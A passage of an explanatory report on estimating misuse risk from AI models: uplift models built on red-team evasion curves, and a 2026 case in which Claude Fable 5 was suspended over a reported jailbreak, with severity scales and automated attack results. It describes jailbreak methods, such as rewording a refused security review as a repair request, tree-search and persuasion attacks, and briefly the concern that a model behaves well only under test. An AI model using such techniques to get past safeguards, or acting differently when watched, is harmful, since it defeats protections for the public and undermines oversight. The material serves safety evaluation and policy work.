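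Finally, the developer has to extend the curve beyond the period of the test, which is risky even with good data. Suppose a red-teamer fulfils ten requests in 100 hours. Extrapolating in a straight line gives 600 hours for 60 requests. But if the red-teamer spent 80 of those 100 hours finding a method and then two hours on each request, 60 requests would take only 200 hours. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation so difficult that they recommend testing continuously while the model is in use, perhaps through a bounty, and giving red-teamers months to search. A developer that tests only occasionally should make more cautious assumptions, because its estimate has to remain valid until the next test.

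### Making red-teamers stand in for attackers

The curve is useful only if real attackers would need at least as long as the red team. Clymer and colleagues would recruit members of the public and contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. They would pay the contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply, and drop those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public would earn money only for requests they fulfil. No contractor should own shares in the developer or gain much from the model's release, since that would be a reason to try less hard.

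Red-teamers would also have at least as much access, information and money as a novice. They could search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer would not train its safeguards on their attempts beyond the normal retraining, because the safeguards might then become good at stopping only these red-teamers.

These rules address several weaknesses of Anthropic's bounties, such as low average pay. But dropping contractors who fall behind could remove someone who is slowly working on a powerful new method. The claim in the safety case is also only that red-teamers are more competent than novices on average. That can be true even if one novice in 50 is better than anyone on the red team, and that novice may be the one who succeeds.

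Another mismatch is that a real attacker may put in much more effort than a red team. To compensate, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguard settings that are easier to get past. The red team should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may share the same blind spots. It would look for cases that contradict the safety case's assumptions, for example that a classifier detects questions about a certain stage of weapons work.

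If a red team fails even with such advantages, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards hold than a failure without them. A success is harder to interpret, because a jailbreak that works on a loosened classifier may not work on the real one, and nobody has measured how many hours of ordinary effort full knowledge replaces. Giving red teams advantages can therefore help a developer set a cautious limit on risk, but it doesn't provide the number of days that Clymer and colleagues need for their calculation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning red-team results into a number that can settle a release decision are underdeveloped.

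### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues convert the evasion curve into risk with what they call an uplift model. It has the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time an attacker is willing to spend, with probability density f_T(t) | Experts on the threat |
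| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests | Red team |
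| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with a protected assistant | Calculated |

The central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With an unprotected assistant, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) days longer. The equation sets the attacker's chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards equal to the chance after r/Q days without them. In this model, safeguards only slow attackers down, as barriers do in the path analysis of a nuclear site.

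The annual risk with the protected assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt,

where the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It gives the average chance of success across attackers who are willing to spend different amounts of time. The uplift is the risk that the assistant adds,

U = R_post − R_none.

R_none, the risk without the assistant, should be the same expression with p_none in place of p_post. The May 2025 text has p_pre there, apparently by mistake. As printed, the formula compares the protected assistant with the unprotected one. In this model safeguards can only slow attackers down, so the result could never be above zero, and every assistant would seem harmless. The AI Security Institute's web page for the paper by Clymer and colleagues lists no correction.

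### How 60 days of delay reduce the risk

In an invented example, an attacker using an unprotected assistant needs answers to 60 requests, makes three a day and always succeeds after 20 days. Safeguards add a day per request, which raises the time to success by 60 days, to 80. How long attackers are willing to persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30).

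With the unprotected assistant, the share of attackers who persist long enough is e^(−20/30), or 51%. With the protected one, it is e^(−80/30), or 7%. If attackers with no assistant would need 120 days, 2% would succeed anyway. The unprotected assistant adds about 50 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and the protected one adds about five, so the safeguards remove roughly 90% of the added risk.

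This reduction doesn't depend on how many people try or how much damage they would do, because a and D multiply every term. As with conditional risk, a developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing either number, but it needs both to decide whether the remaining risk is below its threshold. If one expert expects an attempt every year and another expects one every century, their estimates of annual harm will differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree on everything else.

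The result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, as the following table illustrates for the same 20 and 80 days.

| Average persistence | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 26% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 51% | 7% |
| 60 days | 72% | 26% |
| 120 days | 85% | 51% |

No red team can measure how long attackers persist on average, because that depends on people who want to cause mass harm. Even an accurate average wouldn't show how much further safeguards would help. Suppose that 90% of attackers persist for 10 days on average and the other 10% for 210 days, so the overall average is still 30 days. The protected assistant would again leave 7% of attackers successful, but further safeguards would now help much less, because almost all of the remaining risk would come from the more persistent group. If those safeguards raised the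 time needed to 200 days, 4% of attackers would still succeed, compared with about 0.1% under the original assumption.

Differences between attackers' skills have a similar effect. If the safeguards delay half of the attackers by ten days and the other half by 110, the average delay is still 60 days. But 37% of the faster half succeed and 1% of the slower half, so 19% succeed overall instead of 7%. A developer who put only the red team's average into the model would underestimate the risk by almost two-thirds. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, so a developer who follows their method has to use the whole spread of results.

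Sixty days is a long delay compared with real jailbreak times. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge spent about 50 hours each on average, or just over six working days. Adding that to the 20 days would lower the share of successful attackers only from 51% to 42%. Adding the AI Security Institute's seven hours, about one working day, would lower it to 50%. Neither figure applies to novices or includes the time lost to bans. Still, safeguards would have to delay attackers by 69 days to cut the number of successes by a factor of ten in this example. A universal jailbreak makes such a long delay hard to achieve, because the attacker has to do most of the work only once.

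### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use at once, the 60 days no longer apply and the share of successful attackers returns to 51%. Clymer and colleagues simulate such an event. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop having any effect. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. The simulation counts successes over time, and the researchers combine many runs into a curve of annualised risk.

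With their example values, risk rises after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to exceed the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Because this is less than three months, the promise is enough to keep the risk acceptable. The researchers call the choice of one month arbitrary and suggest that developers rehearse their response before release.

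A developer can't assume it will always have three months. In the 20-day example, suppose that each request takes the same time and that many attempts are under way. An attacker on day 40 has half the answers and now needs ten more days instead of 40. Everyone now works four times as fast, so the rate of success quadruples at once. The first 30 days would bring about 11 times as many successes as a normal month, because people who would have given up halfway now finish. That month would raise the expected number of successes for the year by about 80%. Whether the risk stays below the developer's threshold depends on how far below it was beforehand.

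The developer's month also begins only when the developer identifies the higher risk. A jailbreak may circulate privately for weeks before a red-teamer comes across it, and a later fix can't take back answers that attackers already have. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try, but a widely reported one might attract people who had never considered an attack.

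### Premises that rest on expert judgement

The finished safety case has three main claims. The first is that the pathogen route is the only way the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold. The second is that the risk from that route will stay below the threshold if the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

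Experts support the claim about the pathogen route by interpreting tests of the model's dangerous abilities. If they have overlooked another route, even a perfect evasion curve for the listed requests won't cover it, just as precise calculations for a nuclear site won't cover an entrance missing from its diagram. The developer bases its claim that the safeguards will stay in place on its own commitments and on the judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. The case therefore gives little assurance if someone steals the model and runs it without classifiers.

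The developer must also show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to behave well only during tests, partly because the language models of early 2025 seemed unable to do this reliably. A developer would have to check that judgement again for each new model.

The uplift model rests on six assumptions, some of which the researchers acknowledge are false. Under these assumptions, attempts last at least two weeks, occur at a steady rate and don't affect one another, and the assistant changes the risk only through time. Attackers also make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number a day. The researchers argue that a developer can make up for any errors by choosing cautious values. This works for some of the assumptions. For instance, a developer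 that ignores attackers' fear of arrest will overestimate the risk. A cautious value is harder to find when attackers share a jailbreak, because one discovery can change the result of every attempt.

The evidence for p_pre and p_none is also weak. Controlled trials could provide some better evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how researchers compare people who have access to a model with a control group without access, and attribute the difference in performance to the model. But according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the biological tests that developers report most often are public benchmarks, on which models have quickly reached very high scores. These scores no longer help an expert judge whether a novice using an unprotected model would succeed in 20 days or 60.

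A good answer may also be of little use to a novice. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Amazon's Nova team reports that, by one of its measures, models gave expert-level instructions in all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) but provided material uplift only in the radiological one. If the same is true of the red team's questions, a developer that counts every passing answer as progress will overestimate the risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that safety tests should measure how much a model adds to what a person could do with conventional tools.

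Measuring uplift also requires deciding whether other companies' models belong in the baseline. Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success when no AI assistant is deployed, which leaves open whether other companies' assistants count. Suppose a rival's model allows attackers to succeed in 40 days. In the earlier example, 26% of attackers would then succeed without the developer's own assistant. If attackers needed 80 days with the developer's protected assistant, it would add no risk, because they would use the rival's model instead. This fairly describes what one release adds, but two companies with equally weak safeguards could each point to the other and conclude that their own model adds no risk. A regulator would therefore need to estimate the risk from all available models together.

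Some researchers express uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the expected chance that an attack succeeds with AI by the chance without it, and finds an improvement from current AI in all but two of its models of attacks. In the 20-day example, the ratio is about 28 for the unprotected assistant and almost four for the protected one. Ratios help compare kinds of attack, but they don't show whether the chance of success rose from one in a million to four in a million or from 2% to 7%.

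### Few requests, fast attacks and skilled groups

The argument works best for slow projects that need a lot of help. The next table varies the number of requests attackers need, still assuming that safeguards add one day per request and that attackers persist for 30 days on average.

| Requests needed | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51% | 7% |
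| 30 | 72% | 26% |
| 5 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 99% | 96% |

Safeguards that stop most attackers who need 60 answers hardly affect those who need one. For example, someone who needs one working attack on a piece of software may get it long before the developer's month is over. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can lead to serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. When there are many routes to a kind of harm, they suggest testing an especially easy one, reasoning that attackers who fail at it will probably fail at the others.

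The table also shows why a developer can't apply one model's result to the next. A more capable model might give better answers, so a novice might need only 30 of them. With the same safeguards, 26% of attackers would then succeed instead of 7%, even though the red team's time per request had not changed. GovAI recommends that developers specify how their safeguards will get stronger as a model's biological uplift increases, and that they report separately on each version of a service, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

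The restriction to novices is just as important. A well-funded group could hire people as skilled as the red team and buy several accounts in advance, and it might persist for a year. If such groups persisted for 365 days on average, 80% of them would succeed despite the 60-day delay. A developer could in principle draw a separate curve for them, but it would need a more skilled red team and would have to estimate the plans of organisations it knows very little about.

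Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn developers to be cautious when a decision depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn against choosing the most pessimistic value for every input, because developers would then delay useful products over dangers that are not real.

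The model can at least help a developer decide what to study next. In the 20-day example, the estimated risk depends heavily on whether attackers persist for 30 days or 60, so a developer would learn more from research on past attackers than from measuring the 60-day delay to the nearest day. The model can also show the value of measures outside AI. Better vaccines that halved the damage from a successful attack would halve the risk, however well the safeguards worked.

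### Use by developers and criticism

Developers have published parts of this kind of argument. Amazon's July 2026 framework compares the plans non-experts write with a model's help to what they could do with public tools alone, and separates help writing a new plan from help improving an existing one. Such results could inform p_pre and p_none, but a developer would need other evidence for attackers' persistence and the number of attempts.

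Anthropic has published a safety case for a different danger, that a model might itself work against the people who use it. One of its staff calls this the first such safety case from a leading developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the document, distinguishes this danger from misuse. A summary of the talk says that work on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. This is a reason to be cautious about an example written for an imaginary company. Anthropic has committed to similar reports for future models that advance the state of the art.

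Many developers would first have to do much more groundwork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 11% for risk modelling. The company had promised to watch for models that give attackers material uplift, but had not described the steps by which that uplift would lead to harm. Without knowing these steps, a developer can't choose the red team's requests or work out how many an attacker would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that developers build and release models so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data on them.

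*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that researchers who set out to argue that a system is safe may engage in motivated reasoning. The uplift model gives them many opportunities to do so. A developer whose estimate is slightly above its threshold could lower the estimate by assuming that attackers give up after 25 days instead of 30, and no data would contradict that assumption. In the 20-day example, this change alone would lower the share of successful attackers from 7% to 4%. Having outside reviewers choose the experts could limit the problem, as could requiring the developer to commit to its assumptions before it sees the red team's results.

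Clymer, quoted in the same article, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from helping researchers think more clearly. For example, working on such arguments helped him better understand problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. This benefit is more modest than a reliable estimate of annual harm, but a developer can get it even if every number in its model is a guess.

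## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government had about a day to judge how dangerous a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Officials had heard that Amazon researchers had got past some of the safeguards on the model, which Anthropic had just released. They had no published estimate of who might use the method or how much harm would follow, which is the kind of estimate Clymer and colleagues describe. The government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users.

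Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5.

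### What testers found before the release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, summarises a result from Anthropic's system card, the company's detailed report on the model. The institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out over many steps. CNAS also reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

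Anthropic's claim can still be true if the institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocked too few kinds of request to count as universal. CNAS doesn't say how many it unlocked. Fable 5's safeguards may have lasted no longer than GPT-5.5's against an equally skilled attacker who wanted to make one of those kinds of request.

As with the earlier bounties, the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours doesn't rule out much. Anthropic says the product reaches hundreds of millions of people, and even a tiny share of them could spend far more time on attacks than the testers did. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

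### From a phone call to a worldwide suspension

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

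On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. According to CNAS, the US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

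The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the jailbreak produced

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has helped write international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Although Anthropic chose her, her review is the best independent evidence available.

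In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Finding, repairing and testing flaws is everyday work for defenders, and she calls it the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them.

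Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only the identification of a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same output differently, since a script that tries to exploit a flaw can also test whether the flaw has been fixed.

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same. It reports that in its own tests many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Moussouris agrees that other capable models can do this kind of work, but she reports no comparable test in her review.

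If the results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But the results don't show what else the same method could have produced. An exercise that every model can solve is too easy to reveal whether the method would also have unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. To find out, testers would have to try the method on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities, but its account includes no results from such a test.

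### The safety margin

Anthropic also argues that the researchers got only into a zone it had blocked as a precaution. It deliberately sets the classifiers' threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra zone the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. One setting blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and a stricter setting blocks 99% and 5%. The stricter setting blocks nine more harmful requests but also about 4,000 more harmless ones.

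Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, or sometimes to one of ambiguous purpose, but not to the core requests the company most wants to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor.

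A wide safety margin makes minor jailbreaks easier to find, because the model refuses more harmless requests and each refusal is one that someone could get around. According to Anthropic, other public models found the flaws described in Amazon's report without any bypass, so finding them with those models would not have counted as a jailbreak. A simple count of jailbreaks can therefore make the stricter model's safeguards look weaker.

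But Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and it didn't publish a detailed list of what falls on each side until July, after the dispute. The list sorts cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5 should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into systems and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It should allow many requests in the "low-risk" group, which includes finding flaws that other models can find, and all benign ones, such as repairing known flaws. Most of Amazon's results fit the last two groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to place, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Anthropic would presumably reply that every model it tested could develop this exploit.

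Anthropic called the finding minor but still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix but at least partly right about the effect on defenders.

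The only support for that figure is Anthropic's own statement. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, verified it. In its own post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no success rate.

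### The government's reasons and its critics

According to Anthropic, the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. David Sacks gave the fullest public defence. Fortune (2026) calls him a White House AI adviser, but *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), on Michael Tsai's blog, calls him the recently departed AI czar, so it is unclear how far he spoke for the administration. Sacks argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's abilities will get them. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

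A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. Anthropic says it told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

There is a reasonable case for a short pause. Officials who learn that an easy request gets past a safeguard can't tell by the next afternoon how much the method unlocks, and if it does unlock Mythos, attackers have a dangerous tool until access is paused. But a few days of testing could have settled much of that uncertainty, and the controls lasted 18 days. Moussouris told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what was in the report. According to Fortune (2026), she found the technique easy but thought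 Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Officials also had to explain why they restricted only one company. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos was so far ahead. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he points out that a British group had found an already public OpenAI model just as powerful as the earlier version of Mythos. He adds that a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller model and better "harness" software, the ordinary code that gives a model its tools and directs its work.

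Schneier expects other leading models to catch up within a few months and open-source ones within a year, so a ban on one model can at best delay the problem briefly. He thinks such a delay would be useful if the world used the time to agree on what to do, but that no institution exists to organise this. Because his argument is about the spread of capabilities, it would hold even if Amazon's jailbreak had been serious.

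### A scale for severity

Anthropic, Amazon and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Output at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts |
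| Breadth | How many different attacks the same technique helps with | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

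The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because the company has no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

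In Anthropic's worked example, a hypothetical jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw before then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a textbook attack on a database gets CJS-0.

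### What a score adds to a count of hours

The AI Security Institute's specialist needed seven hours for one jailbreak, but that figure covers only the effort before the first success. The CJS scale also includes ease of weaponisation, which assumes the attacker already has the technique, so it describes the later part of what Clymer and colleagues call the evasion curve. A jailbreak's CJS score can also change after the test. If someone posts the jailbreak online, its discoverability rises to the maximum, although the time recorded for the first success stays the same.

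If each score is roughly the logarithm of what it measures, adding the scores multiplies the underlying quantities. The scale then resembles the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence that Cox criticised, and has a similar weakness because its factors are not independent. Many people will stumble upon a technique that works on the first try, so an assessor who scores it highly for both ease and discoverability may be counting much of the same danger twice.

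The biggest judgement an assessor makes is the capability gain, as Amazon's finding illustrates. By Anthropic's account the gain was zero, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0 even though it was very easy and is now public. An assessor who thought the exploit demonstration helped attackers a little would score the gain above zero, and the high scores for ease and discoverability would then count in full. A small disagreement about one criterion could therefore move the result by more than one level. Anthropic and the government would still have disagreed after using the scale, but they could have seen from it that capability gain was the first thing to test.

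Experience with ordinary software gives further reasons for caution. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, was a model for Anthropic's proposal. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. US federal policy has since moved away from deadlines based on CVSS scores. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on one that answers customers' questions.

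Resilient Cyber also suggests that an independent body own the scale, because the companies drafting it sell the models it will rate. It proposes OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author helped found that project and admits being biased.

### How a government could handle the next report

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet AI companies every month, so that officials know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess the risk, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public.

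Testing other companies' models would have addressed the central dispute over Fable 5. If government testers had gotten the same results from GPT-5.5, officials would not have had to rely on Anthropic for that information.

CNAS also proposes four criteria. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, and "unlocks", the danger of what the model reveals, is close to capability gain. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This distinction would have been useful for the institute's pre-release jailbreak, which took hours to develop for single questions and days for longer tasks.

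The government would then match its response to the assessment. The mildest option is to have the company patch the jailbreak. Stronger options, in order, are a broader correction of the safeguards, access only for users with a verified identity, and a public shutdown. CNAS points out that the government can also protect the likely targets of an attack, which would help even if attackers got the same capability from another model. It leaves officials to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response.

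Anthropic has promised some of what such a process would need, including earlier access to models and safeguards for government testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It says it will start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using against a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. These commitments are voluntary, although the company also calls for regulation that would apply to all leading developers.

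### Other claims against Fable 5

Others besides Amazon's researchers also claimed jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. 0DIN, a bounty programme for weaknesses in AI, says it already had 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the Amazon report became news. That count is self-reported, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that its researchers find weaknesses early. A jailbreak in 0DIN's count could also be minor by Anthropic's definition, so 0DIN and Anthropic could both be right about the same 11.

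Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that experts were still looking. It also opened a programme on HackerOne for outsiders to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The announcements describe how to take part but contain no results.

### An automated study and its rechecked successes

The largest public set of results on Fable 5 comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the automated study mentioned earlier in which many of one method's successes came at the first step. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence first compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8, and later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. The study describes 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to copyright. An open-weight model without refusal training carried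 out the attacks.

Franco used four kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacking model tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising. In step-by-step refinement, it keeps rewriting a request in response to refusals. A persuasion attack rewords the request once, and the fourth kind disguises the request in a fixed way. One attempt at a tree search or refinement can include many prompts.

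The attacks needed a quick automated judge to guide them, and such judges make many mistakes. Franco therefore had five models from different companies recheck every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. They confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 apparent successes against the three models under attack, or 47%. For step-by-step refinement against Opus 4.8, they confirmed only 15.5%.

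| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The refinement attacks covered only part of the request list, and a different part for each model, so that row is a poor basis for comparing the models. The rates also depend heavily on the rule for counting votes. For tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5's rate was 2.72% under the four-vote rule. It would have been 4.45% if one vote were enough and 0.82% if all five judges had to agree. The true rates could be higher, because the panel never saw successes that the first judge missed, and no person has checked the answers on a large scale.

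On cybersecurity, the government's concern, tree search and persuasion together succeeded on Fable 5 four times in roughly 1,450 attempts (0.28%), compared with a success rate of 9.24% on Opus 4.8. This is good independent evidence that Anthropic's stricter cyber safeguards work against automated attacks of this strength. The study didn't grade how much each answer would help an attacker, so it can't show whether any of the four successes was more serious than Amazon's finding.

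Much of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. It replied to 56% of the prompts in these two kinds of attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 is not much harder to break by tree search once it replies. But for a developer that wants to keep harmful answers from users, blocking a harmful request is still a success, whichever layer blocks it. Safeguards can also block legitimate users, and the study didn't measure how many harmless requests each model refused.

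Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded against it 8.19% of the time, three times the rate for Fable 5, although the cybersecurity rate remained low at 1.17%. Some of the increase may come from the newer attacking model Franco used for Fable 5.1. He doubts that this explains all of it, because a stronger attacker should have done better throughout, and tree search on child-safety requests succeeded only about half as often as before. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he has not yet done so.
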